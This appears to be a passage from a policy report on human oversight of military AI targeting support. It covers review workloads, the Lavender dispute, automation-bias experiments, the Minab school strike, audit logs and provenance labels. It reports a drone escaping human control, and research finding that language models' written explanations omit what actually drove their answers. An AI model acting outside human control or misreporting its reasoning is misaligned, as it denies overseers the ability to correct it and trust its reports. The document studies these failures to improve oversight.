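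Training takes skilled people away from other work, and it has to continue after the first course because analysts lose skills they leave to software. Pfaff also discusses an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that control can get worse as AI gets better, because people watch a machine less closely when it seldom fails. Reviewers should therefore work some cases without the system. If their unaided results decline from one quarter to the next, they are losing the ability to catch its errors, even if their results with the system still look good.

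A reviewer's authority to refuse depends on small details of the software as well as on rank. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a written justification and a call to a superior, tired reviewers will approve. Approving and refusing should take about equal effort, and a refusal should stand unless a named senior officer overrides it and records why. The drawback is that a cautious junior officer will sometimes block a valid target, which may be gone before anyone hears the appeal.

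Reviewers who lack this authority, or don't use it, usually refuse almost no recommendations. However, reviewers of an excellent system would also refuse very few, so the refusal rate is informative only alongside the system's error rate. If tests show that one recommendation in ten is wrong and reviewers refuse one in 200, they are approving at least 19 of every 20 wrong recommendations. A high refusal rate can also mislead, since some people reject correct recommendations because they come from a machine (algorithm aversion).

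Finally, somebody must be able to call a halt while it still makes a difference, as officials did with the Chinese ship. Nobody can undo a strike, so the pause has to come before launch. A pause delays action, and an adversary could jam or imitate the channel for halt orders. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) describes a recent US Navy test in which a drone escaped human control for three minutes and caused a tugboat to capsize. The drone was not a decision-support system, but the case suggests how little time there can be to intervene. Exercises should check whether a halt order arrives in time and whether people know who may give it.

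### How many recommendations ten people can check

Before signing a contract, a buyer can calculate whether reviewers will have enough time. Suppose an independent check takes 20 minutes, enough to open the sources, consult one that the system did not use, and write down a reason. Ten reviewers working eight hours each have 4,800 minutes a day, so they can check 240 recommendations.

| Recommendations per day | Average time for each | Share that ten reviewers can check independently | Reviewers needed to check all |
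|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 20 minutes | 100% | 10 |
| 600 | 8 minutes | 40% | 25 |
| 3,000 | 1.6 minutes | 8% | 125 |

These figures are generous because they leave out breaks, handovers and meetings. They also hold only if work arrives evenly. If half of the 600 recommendations arrive in the same two hours, the reviewers have four minutes for each.

Human review can also become ineffective without any change to the review procedure. Target-recognition software typically gives each possible match a score and reports those above a threshold. If an engineer lowers the threshold and the daily list grows from 600 items to 3,000, the same reviewers still approve every item, as the rules require, but have 96 seconds for each instead of 8 minutes.

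### Every output, exceptions or high stakes

When every output is reviewed, a person checks each recommendation before anyone uses it. This suits a system that produces a few dozen recommendations a day. At higher volumes, reviewers give a routine supply estimate as much attention as a proposed strike, and the table shows how the average time per item falls.

In review by exception, a person intervenes in only some of the system's decisions. In one version, the software refers only the items for which it reports low confidence. In another, often called "on the loop", the system acts by itself while a human supervises, and Bode notes that the human may have only a time-limited veto. With such a veto, the system proceeds unless the supervisor objects in time, even if the supervisor was looking at another screen.

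Referral by confidence saves a great deal of labour. If the software flags 150 of its 3,000 daily recommendations, ten reviewers can fully check them in a combined 3,000 minutes. But if 2 percent of the other 2,850 are wrong, 57 errors pass every day, all in recommendations the software had rated as high-confidence. A fluent hallucination like the one about the ship's cargo could easily be among them. The reviewers have 1,800 minutes left each day, enough to check 90 unflagged recommendations chosen at random. They would find only one or two errors a day, but within a month they would have a fair estimate of how many were getting through.

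Under the third arrangement, people review only what exceeds a consequence threshold, at the point where information becomes a commitment to act. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) names some obvious candidates for review: the choice of target, the kind of force, and the weight given to likely civilian harm. Setting the threshold is difficult because consequences depend on how information is used. The false report about the ship became dangerous only when commanders acted on it. A threshold based on document type would have missed it, but requiring a full check before anyone moved forces on an AI-assisted claim would have caught it in time, provided the claim was labeled as AI-assisted.

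For most headquarters, a consequence threshold of this kind, combined with random checks below it, is probably the best use of scarce reviewers. However, it lets small errors accumulate. A wrong label on a shared map may seem harmless for weeks before someone uses it to plan a strike.

Whichever form of review a force chooses, the reviewer comes in near the end. Bode objects that focusing on this late stage draws attention away from earlier ones, such as preparing the data. By the time a recommendation reaches a reviewer, other people have chosen which records the system learned from, what score counts as a match and how many errors are acceptable. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. It wants Congress to require certification before a contract is awarded, with a document that lists representative training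 data, known failure modes and appropriate uses.

A named official should sign for the threshold and the permitted error rate, and should set both with the number of reviewers in mind. Requiring a signature for each new threshold will slow updates. But if nobody can say who chose the current figure, the most important human decision in the process has not been reviewed.

### The dispute over Lavender

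Israel's war in Gaza produced the best-known dispute over review times. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation based on the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described software that marks people as suspected militants and said it had at one point listed as many as 37,000. The two outlets had earlier reported on Gospel, a system that marks buildings and structures (Common Dreams).

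According to the passage excerpted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), officers had sweeping permission early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists and were not required to examine the raw intelligence behind them. One source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that he normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that it was a man.

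One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days, while ten people spending 20 minutes on each would need about 154. Choices made before the review mattered at least as much as the time spent on it. Abraham's sources said the army adopted the lists knowing the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten, and one of them said the training data had included civil defence workers. Checking that a target was male could not correct either problem.

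The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputed the account. In a reply that the AI Incident Database reproduces, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. On a page published later, the IDF described Gospel and Lavender as tools that help analysts focus on relevant information and called reports that the systems select targets autonomously "completely false".

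Fortune (2024) noted that the sources were anonymous and that it could not verify their accounts. UPI (2024) doubted the army's distinction between a database and a target list, because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, which makes a database of supposed Hamas members in effect a list of potential targets. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* lends the sources some support, citing an earlier Middle East Eye report in which an Israeli intelligence officer said that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

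The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Abraham's sources described people who approved targets too quickly, so denying that the software chose targets autonomously does not address their claim. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts at least partly consistent and raises the question of what happened after the software's initial processing, since collecting data on a person is not the same as analysing it. An officer under pressure may spend 20 seconds on a target even if a directive requires independent examination. But one officer's habit does not establish the average for an army. Logs of review times and refusals would settle much of this. If the error rate was about one in ten, effective reviewers would have rejected roughly that share of names.

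### Does review give up the advantage of speed?

Commanders want these systems for their speed. Admiral Cooper of Central Command said that AI helps leaders make smarter decisions "faster than the enemy can react", according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). If the enemy acts immediately on its software's recommendations, a force that stops to check every answer may lose people and opportunities. Pfaff agrees that decision advantage includes speed, but says that it also requires better decisions and that speed is much easier to measure. An organisation that rewards what it can measure will probably cut the checks first.

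The objection holds for some decisions. A ship's crew may have a minute or less to stop an incoming missile, which would hit before a 20-minute review ended. Directive 3000.09 already exempts such defences from some of its approvals. For these systems, human judgment has to come earlier, when officers decide where the defence may fire, at what kinds of object and for how long. They also need a way to switch it off.

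Human intervention sometimes makes things worse. Kahn gives the example of the F/A-18 fighter, whose pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from a carrier because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can. The Navy's manual tells them to "remain out of the loop" while monitoring closely. But a catapult launch is a narrow task with known physics, and the Navy has done it often enough to know how well the computer performs. Nobody had comparable evidence that a chatbot could recognise nuclear components in a cargo manifest.

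Most of what a decision-support system produces is less urgent. Buildings do not move, a cargo ship takes days to cross an ocean, and a draft war plan or an intelligence report can usually wait 20 minutes. Mobile missile launchers fall in between, because they may drive away during the check. Staff can verify in advance what the launchers look like and which areas hold civilians, so that they only have to confirm the location and the immediate surroundings during the check.

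A 20-minute check of each target appears manageable even in a campaign with thousands of targets. The unofficial rate for the Iran campaign is about 340 AI-assisted strikes a day. At that rate, checking each strike for 20 minutes would occupy roughly 15 full-time reviewers. Some checks would take far longer, and people would also have to examine targets that never led to a strike. But even at two hours each, the strikes would need only 86 reviewers. People with the right expertise might be hard to find, but 86 reviewers would be a very small part of a force able to carry out 340 strikes a day.

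## Measuring whether people catch the system's errors

Reviewers who have the time and authority to refuse a bad recommendation may still fail to recognise one. To measure how often that happens, testers have to give them recommendations known to be wrong and count how many they accept.

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake. When a system does give advice, there are four possible outcomes.

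| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| The advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

Reviewers can err by accepting a wrong recommendation or by rejecting a right one, and a unit that measures only one of these errors can improve its score by making the other worse. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. After a stern briefing on automation bias, reviewers reject 90 of the wrong ones, but also 300 of the 900 right ones. The unit would score well if it counted only the wrong recommendations caught, even though its reviewers had rejected a third of the system's useful output, which may have included a warning of a real attack.

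### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing the nearly 300 people on board. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. The crew was under extreme stress because the ship was fighting Iranian vessels, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship a year earlier.

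Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, interpret the case as the crew rejecting correct output. Kahn's earlier account with Probasco and Kinoshita says more cautiously that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. The remedy depends on which account is right. Evidence of the system's reliability would help a crew that distrusts it, but a crew that never took in the reading needs a clearer display or more practice under stress.

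The Army's Patriot crews relied on wrong output in Iraq in 2003. Two of their 11 launches shot down allied aircraft, killing three people, according to Breaking Defense. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode that required a person to confirm the engagement, and that person approved firing on a track the system had misidentified. Kahn and colleagues trace this partly to the Army's choices. Its guidance made automatic engagement the default, its training relied on rote drills, and crews had learned to trust the system after its success in the 1991 Gulf War. The Navy runs a very similar system, Aegis, but involves more sailors in identification and gives them more warnings that parts of the system can fail.

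Accidents like these show that both errors happen, but estimating how often requires an experiment, because nobody investigates the occasions when a crew catches a mistake.

### The nine-country experiment

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had a guide to wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape.

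Five practice rounds came first, with no time limit and immediate feedback. Ten test rounds followed, five easier and five harder. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds depending on the difficulty, and the harder pictures hid one feature completely. After each answer, participants usually received a suggestion from a "team member" and could change their minds. The researchers varied three things at random:

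- whether the team member was an AI algorithm or a human analyst
- whether it had undergone extensive testing and training for the task or was still going through them
- whether its suggestion was right or wrong

That makes eight conditions. In a ninth, participants got no suggestion and no chance to change their answer.

Participants switched answers in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received a suggestion. This rate measures influence, not error, since about half the suggestions were right. Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's AI knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index and modelled how the chance of switching after AI advice varied with it. The chance was 20 percent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 percent, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. They attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little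 about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

If this is right, a one-day introduction to AI could leave a reviewer more dependent on it. But the upper end of the curve is based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index whose highest score was 0.86, and only 25 of 9,016 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The study also compared people who already differed in background, rather than testing the same people before and after teaching them about AI.

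Skill at the task mattered too. Among people who received AI advice, those who failed every practice round switched more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect practice scores.

### Cadets against the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

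The researchers report two sets of switching rates without explaining the difference. Their descriptive tables show 23 percent for the public and 14 percent for the cadets, while their text gives 11.6 and 6.5 percent. The table figures are safer to use because they cover every round with a suggestion and match the measure in the nine-country study. On either measure, the cadets switched about 40 percent less often than the public.

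To count errors, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds with AI advice, since participants could check those pictures against the guide.

| | Public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice (automation bias) | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice (algorithm aversion) | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the other group but just as averse to the system's advice. Only the difference in automation bias was statistically significant. Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups discounted correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice.

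The conclusion about aversion is doubtful. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But the public's total of 1,592 is almost exactly the number of all their easier rounds with AI advice (45 percent of 7,020 rounds, halved), and the cadets' total fits the same pattern. If the table does include every such round, a participant who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice from the AI and kept the answer was counted as rejecting correct advice, and many of the 718 apparent rejections may have been agreement.

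Counting all rounds also makes automation bias look rarer than it was, because nobody can follow wrong advice in a round where the advice is right. A better measure uses only the rounds with wrong advice, in which the researchers' model predicted that 18.2 percent of the public and 8.3 percent of the cadets would follow it.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the gap, though they say they cannot prove it. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 percent right in practice, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a team member, so some of the public's "bias" was sensible. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, which suggests that skill does not fully explain it. But in the same model, a person's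 background in AI had no detectable effect on errors, which makes it harder to credit the cadets' AI education.

The two groups also differed in other ways. The public took the test in 2022, before chatbots became common, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets all attended one American academy, and 72 percent of them were men, compared with 43 percent of the public. Of those invited, 45 percent chose to take part, for a little course credit. They were also students, and a cadet sorting pictures of aircraft in a 12-minute survey may behave quite differently from a commander under fire.

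The error rate of the advice may matter even more. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. The advice in these experiments was wrong half the time. A fielded system that is wrong once in a hundred times could mislead far more than 8 percent of well-trained officers when it fails. Neither experiment measured errors of omission.

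Unlike the public, the cadets responded to what they were told about the adviser's testing. By the measure in the text, they switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was not, and they barely distinguished between AI and human advisers. The researchers see this as justified confidence. But the "extensively tested" adviser was right no more often than the other, so the cadets were trusting a label, which is a good habit only when the label is based on real test results.

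### Decisions to shoot

Other experiments resembled combat more closely and found little automation bias. Shereshevsky (2026) argues in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that legal scholars have repeated the fear of automation bias so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence. With Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, he tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. The abstract of their paper, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, but more detailed information removed this difference.

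This result shows whom people prefer to believe, not whether they notice wrong recommendations. A detailed explanation might help a reviewer judge a recommendation, or it might just make any recommendation more persuasive. To find out which, researchers would have to attach equally good explanations to wrong recommendations and see whether approvals fell.

The study also does not settle the argument over Lavender, the Israeli system whose users reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target. A participant in an experiment has no queue of names to clear and knows researchers are watching. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of seconds-long reviews were probably wrong and that the real issue was the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, testing individual officers would not have revealed the problem, because they were following the rules.

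*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 81 Australian officer cadets played a gunner protecting a patrol. Each cadet watched 12 short clips of a stranger approaching with a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no detectable difference, whether right or wrong, apparently because the cadets trusted their own eyes. With only 81 cadets, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

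The Australian result may hold mainly where people can see the evidence for themselves. Anyone can look at a screen and tell a camera from a rifle, but the analyst in the Chinese ship case was asking a chatbot what a cargo manifest meant. There is much less research on that kind of error. US Army War College experiments with serving staff officers found that language models lacked reliable calculation, geographical reasoning and long-term memory, according to Military Strategy Magazine, but this doesn't show whether the officers noticed the mistakes. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at two American war colleges and found that they trusted AI more when it served non-lethal purposes and when humans kept some control, though officers with such careful views can still miss a false statement that is fluently written.

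### A test that a unit can run

A headquarters can adopt the method of these experiments more safely than it can apply their percentages. The test has four parts, some supported by much stronger evidence than others.

Reviewers should record their own judgment before the software displays its advice. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a reviewer agreed independently or deferred to the software. This way of measuring is well established, since both aircraft experiments depended on it. It may also make people think harder, but the experiments can't show that because every participant had to answer before seeing the advice. It takes time, so a unit would probably do it only in exercises and for a sample of routine work.

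Trainers then mix known errors into the recommendations. They should also include correct recommendations that reviewers are likely to doubt, and real threats that the software does not flag. The experiments support planting errors to measure detection. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes a related method, Joint Activity Testing, which compares how people perform with strong, mediocre and poor AI. Its developers, who have used it in healthcare, report that experts often struggle to recognise AI mistakes and recover from them.

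Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, because reviewers will soon become more alert if half the recommendations are wrong. Measuring detection with so few errors takes many cases. Suppose ten reviewers each judge 200 cases, 5 percent of them wrong, which gives 100 planted errors. If they catch 80, the unit's true detection rate is probably between 71 and 87 percent. But for a single reviewer who catches eight out of ten, the range is roughly 49 to 94 percent, which is far too wide to pass or fail anyone. Trainers must also keep the exercise separate from live systems, so that an invented target never reaches a real strike list.

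The unit should use the results to calculate how often reviewers switched from a right answer to the software's wrong one, and how often they kept a wrong answer when the software was right. Counting this way avoids the problem in the West Point table. The unit should count missed threats separately.

Next, reviewers work through comparable cases at the pace of a real operation. The experimental evidence on time pressure is thin. Participants in the nine-country study switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid part of the aircraft, so time pressure may not have caused the increase. The Vincennes case is a better reason to test reviewers at operational speed. If they catch most errors in 20 minutes but few in two, the commander learns that two-minute reviews offer little protection.

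Finally, the unit retrains its reviewers and tests them again on new cases, ideally comparing them with colleagues who have not yet been retrained. This step has the least evidence, because the West Point study compared two different groups once, and none of the other experiments tested the same people before and after training.

Some evidence hints at what the training and the software should contain. The Patriot incidents are a reason to avoid rote drills. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users, and possibly requalification when a system changes. Research cited in the West Point study supports interfaces that make users verify an output independently, and suggests that simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust. On-screen warnings may not be enough. In December 2023, after a series of crashes, Tesla recalled two million cars and updated their driver-assistance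 software with more prominent alerts. Four months later, American regulators opened an investigation that covered the update.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that military academies should make officers write out their reasoning and practise challenging AI output, but they do not test these measures. They also cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time even when these were demonstrably wrong, many times the 8 percent predicted for West Point cadets. Because published rates differ so much, a commander who wants to know how many errors a particular staff misses will have to test that staff on the system it actually uses.

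## Keeping records that let a recommendation be traced and audited

An audit trail is a set of records that lets an independent reviewer reconstruct how a system produced a recommendation and what people did with it. Staff who catch planted errors in an exercise may still approve a real target without opening the source, and only records of real work would reveal that. Investigators need the same records when something goes wrong, as when American missiles hit a school that an old intelligence record listed as a military site.

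### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The fullest account is Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. It reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media say 168 children and 14 teachers died, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, so most public information about the American side comes from unnamed officials.

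The outdated data is the best-established part of the story, because satellite images support it. In 2013 the school and the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base formed one compound. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis that dates the wall between them to 2013–2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had its own website. An American analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 and logged them, but in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility in 2026.

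Planners entered the old classification into Maven along with their other candidates, and the site was among the recommended targets for the first day. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in those 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before Maven, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Preparing target lists had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, but much of that work now took minutes. People still reviewed the site at several stages. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high throughout.

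According to CNN's sources, as summarised in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), the Pentagon's target-development platform carried alerts that old records needed checking again, and senior commanders set those alerts aside to move quickly. Much of the data was more than ten years old. Analysts had refreshed mobile and higher-threat targets first, which left fixed sites largely unverified.

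Both accounts could be true if the alert stayed in the database and the classification was passed on without it. Later reviewers would then have seen a label that looked certain, with no warning about its age. Nobody outside the inquiry has established whether this happened, but a log of who saw the alert and who dismissed it would make that clear.

Maven's role is disputed. Officials involved in the inquiry said some Central Command staff relied too much on its AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information, though it is unclear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Albergotti's sources had also blamed people. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role unclear, but reports a preliminary Central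 Command assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list.

Nothing published suggests that Maven introduced the error, but it may have made the error more dangerous by turning an old database entry into a priority target. An investigator would need to know how Maven ranked the site, whether its screens showed the record's age, and whether anyone checked that age.

Central Command's civilian-harm team, whose work includes mapping where civilians are, might have provided another check, but it had shrunk from ten people to one, and no member reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have exposed the mistake. In *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, Zhang (2026) presents the software as a replacement for the team's staff.

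Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software and the procedure around it, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of a September Bloomberg report. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Planners also draw on more open-source information and follow stricter procedures for refreshing a target before anyone authorises a strike. One person familiar with the new checks said they had already caught some anomalies, which is encouraging but impossible to measure.

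Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a school and staff drop the target, the old entry remains until somebody changes it at the source, and any other system that reads the entry can repeat the mistake. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the two main targeting databases, an old one and its delayed replacement, according to The Decoder. Staff may also check data less carefully themselves, because the new checks give them more reason to expect Maven to catch stale entries.

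### What each record should contain

Eleven fields are enough to trace most recommendations. The right-hand column gives example entries from an invented case in which an analyst asks a system about a warehouse in a foreign port.

| Field | What to record | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Source and its date | Each original source, when someone collected it and when someone last verified it | Photograph of 3 March 2024; site record last verified 11 June 2019 |
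| Collection method | How the information was obtained | Commercial satellite; analyst's site survey |
| Model and version | Exact version and settings, including any randomness | Model K, version 4.2.1, randomness 0.7 |
| Prompt | The full question and any standing instructions the user cannot see | "What is warehouse 14 used for?" plus instruction file 88 |
| Retrieved material | A fixed copy of everything the system looked up | Site record; 2023 port summary, written from the site record |
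| Output | The unaltered answer | "Warehouse 14 may store missile launchers." |
| Stated uncertainty | The likelihood given and what supports it | "Likely"; no test results behind it |
| Human edits | Each change, with its author and time | Analyst changed "may store" to "stores", 09:12 |
| Approver | Who approved it and which sources they opened | Major, operations staff; opened the port summary only |
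| Time spent | Time from first opening to approval | 2 minutes 10 seconds |
| Action taken | What happened next, including nothing | Drone sent to watch the site |

A reviewer can find several problems in this record without knowing how the model works. Both retrieved documents come from the same source, which nobody has verified since 2019. The analyst edited out the doubt before the major saw the claim, and the major never opened the photograph. The claim has so far led only to a surveillance flight, so there is still time to correct it.

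Wei and Shu (2026) propose a similar log in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, a conceptual paper without experiments. Their log would also record which automatic rules the system triggered, which helps when a filter has blocked or altered an answer.

Software can capture most of these fields automatically. It cannot detect whether a person read a page or left it open during a phone call, so a long review time is weak evidence of a careful review, though a two-minute one may be strong evidence of a cursory one. If every edit is recorded, analysts who expect investigators to read their drafts may settle awkward questions by phone instead. A force can weaken that incentive by using routine logs mainly to find faults in the system and disciplining only people who ignored a known warning.

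### Checking, reconstructing and finding patterns

A commander checking a recommendation before acting has little time and needs only a few of these fields. The approval screen should show the age of the oldest important source, the number of independent origins, any warning that someone dismissed, and whether AI inferred the central claim. At Minab, a line reading "site last verified more than ten years ago" might have prompted someone to look at a recent photograph.

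An investigator needs the whole record as it stood at the time, including documents the system retrieved but did not use. The software should add new entries and never overwrite old ones. It can also store each entry with a hash, a short code calculated from the entry's contents that changes if anyone alters them. If each entry includes the hash of the one before it, nobody can change an old entry undetected without recalculating every later hash. Someone who controls the entire log could still do that, so a separate office should regularly receive a copy of the latest hash.

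Analysts can find patterns across many cases more easily if every record uses the same fields, in a form that a computer can count. Suppose a command has approved 12,000 recommendations and learns that one bad strike relied on a site record more than five years old. A single search might find 900 other approvals that relied on records that old, and analysts could recheck any not yet acted on. They could also use the log to discover that approvals take half as long at night, or that one unreliable informant was the source of dozens of apparently separate reports. The log has to include refusals and abandoned operations as well as strikes, or nobody can calculate how often the system was wrong.

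### Why the model's explanation is not enough

A stored output shows what the system displayed but not why. A language model calculates how probable each possible next word is and usually chooses with some randomness, so it can answer the same question differently each time. If an investigator asks it to explain the answer, it generates the explanation in the same way, so the explanation may match what drove the answer or may only sound plausible.

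*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. The researchers gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A even when it was wrong, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Models that write out their reasoning before answering are more informative but still unreliable. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint in a 2025 test by Anthropic researchers, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Later models may do better, but an investigator would need evidence that the model in question does.

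Rerunning the case with one thing changed gives better evidence. If the prompt, settings, retrieved documents and model version were saved, investigators could ask the warehouse question 50 times with the 2019 site record and 50 times without it. If the answer mentions missile launchers in 46 of the runs with the record and 3 of the runs without it, the answer probably depended on that record. A single run of each would be weak evidence because the model's answers vary randomly. The comparison does not reveal the model's internal workings, but investigators mostly need to know which piece of information led to the mistake.

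### Labels that survive a summary

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, says AI makes it much easier to feel confident while seeing less of where the data came from (quoted in Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*). Provenance labels are meant to show that origin, but most sit at the top of a document and are lost when software copies out a paragraph.

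Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical case in which exercise planners invent a missile strike. One AI assistant summarises it, a second turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The label marking it as an exercise is lost along the way. An officer then receives three documents that agree because they all come from the same fiction. In 1979, exercise material caused a real alert without AI.

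Labels last longer when they are attached to each claim rather than to the whole document. The software around the language model should store them, because the model may leave them out when it rewrites a paragraph. Each claim gets an identifier that points to its original sources. When the system merges several claims into one sentence, it gives that sentence all their identifiers and warnings. If one of five inputs is exercise material, the summary stays marked as exercise material until a person removes the fictional part. A claim without a label is treated as unverified. The software can then count original sources instead of documents, so the officer in the example would see one source instead of three.

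Labels for AI-generated material should specify what the AI did. If every document that has passed through a spelling checker is labelled "AI-assisted", readers will soon ignore the label. With "Translated by AI", a reader knows to consult someone who knows the original language, and with "Summarised by AI", to check the summary against the full text. "Inferred by AI" means that the claim may not appear in any source, and the report on the Chinese ship should have had that label beside the cargo.

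A label is lost when an analyst reads a chatbot's answer and types it into a report by hand. A digital signature does not prevent this. It can prove that nobody altered a label after it was attached, but the label may already have been false. Eurasia Review suggests testing the labels by removing one during an exercise or replaying a stale briefing, then measuring what gets through.

### What American intelligence standards already require

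Two directives already require American intelligence analysts to record part of this information. One of them, Intelligence Community Directive 203, on analytic standards, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, which can depend on the age of the information. They must also explain their uncertainty and separate what the sources reported from what they assume or conclude. The directive assigns probability ranges to words, so "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. It also distinguishes an analyst's confidence in a judgment from the likelihood of the event.

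Directive 206 requires analytic products to cite the reports behind their claims, so that readers can consult them, and to describe anything that affects a source's credibility. An analyst who follows it would cite a ship's manifest, not the chatbot that interpreted it.

The directives are meant for readers of finished analysis, so they cover the first and seventh rows of the table well and much of the second. They do not require a record of the prompt, the time an approver spent or the action that followed. They also do not make a database entry used for targeting into a properly sourced assessment. When a language model writes "likely", the word means 55 to 80 percent only if about that share of the claims it marks this way prove true.

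These standards are a good foundation for AI-assisted reports, which should also record the model, its version, the prompt and the retrieved material. The governance policy that President Trump ordered in his June memorandum could add this requirement.

### Who checks the records

Commanders can audit fastest because they have the clearances and control the staff. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the Minab strike. But commanders may also be examining their own decisions. Admiral Cooper, whose command carried out the strike, ordered the inquiry. Officials said in September that its report had been nearly complete for several months. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military also delayed a related intelligence review.

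An inspector general is outside the chain of command and has a legal right to the department's records. The Pentagon's inspector general can also examine a whole programme instead of a single strike, as the office did in May 2026 when it reviewed the department's civilian-harm work. The office's independence is limited, because the defense secretary can block some audits involving sensitive operations or intelligence, though he must tell Congress, and the president can dismiss the inspector general, as President Trump did with the previous one in January 2025.

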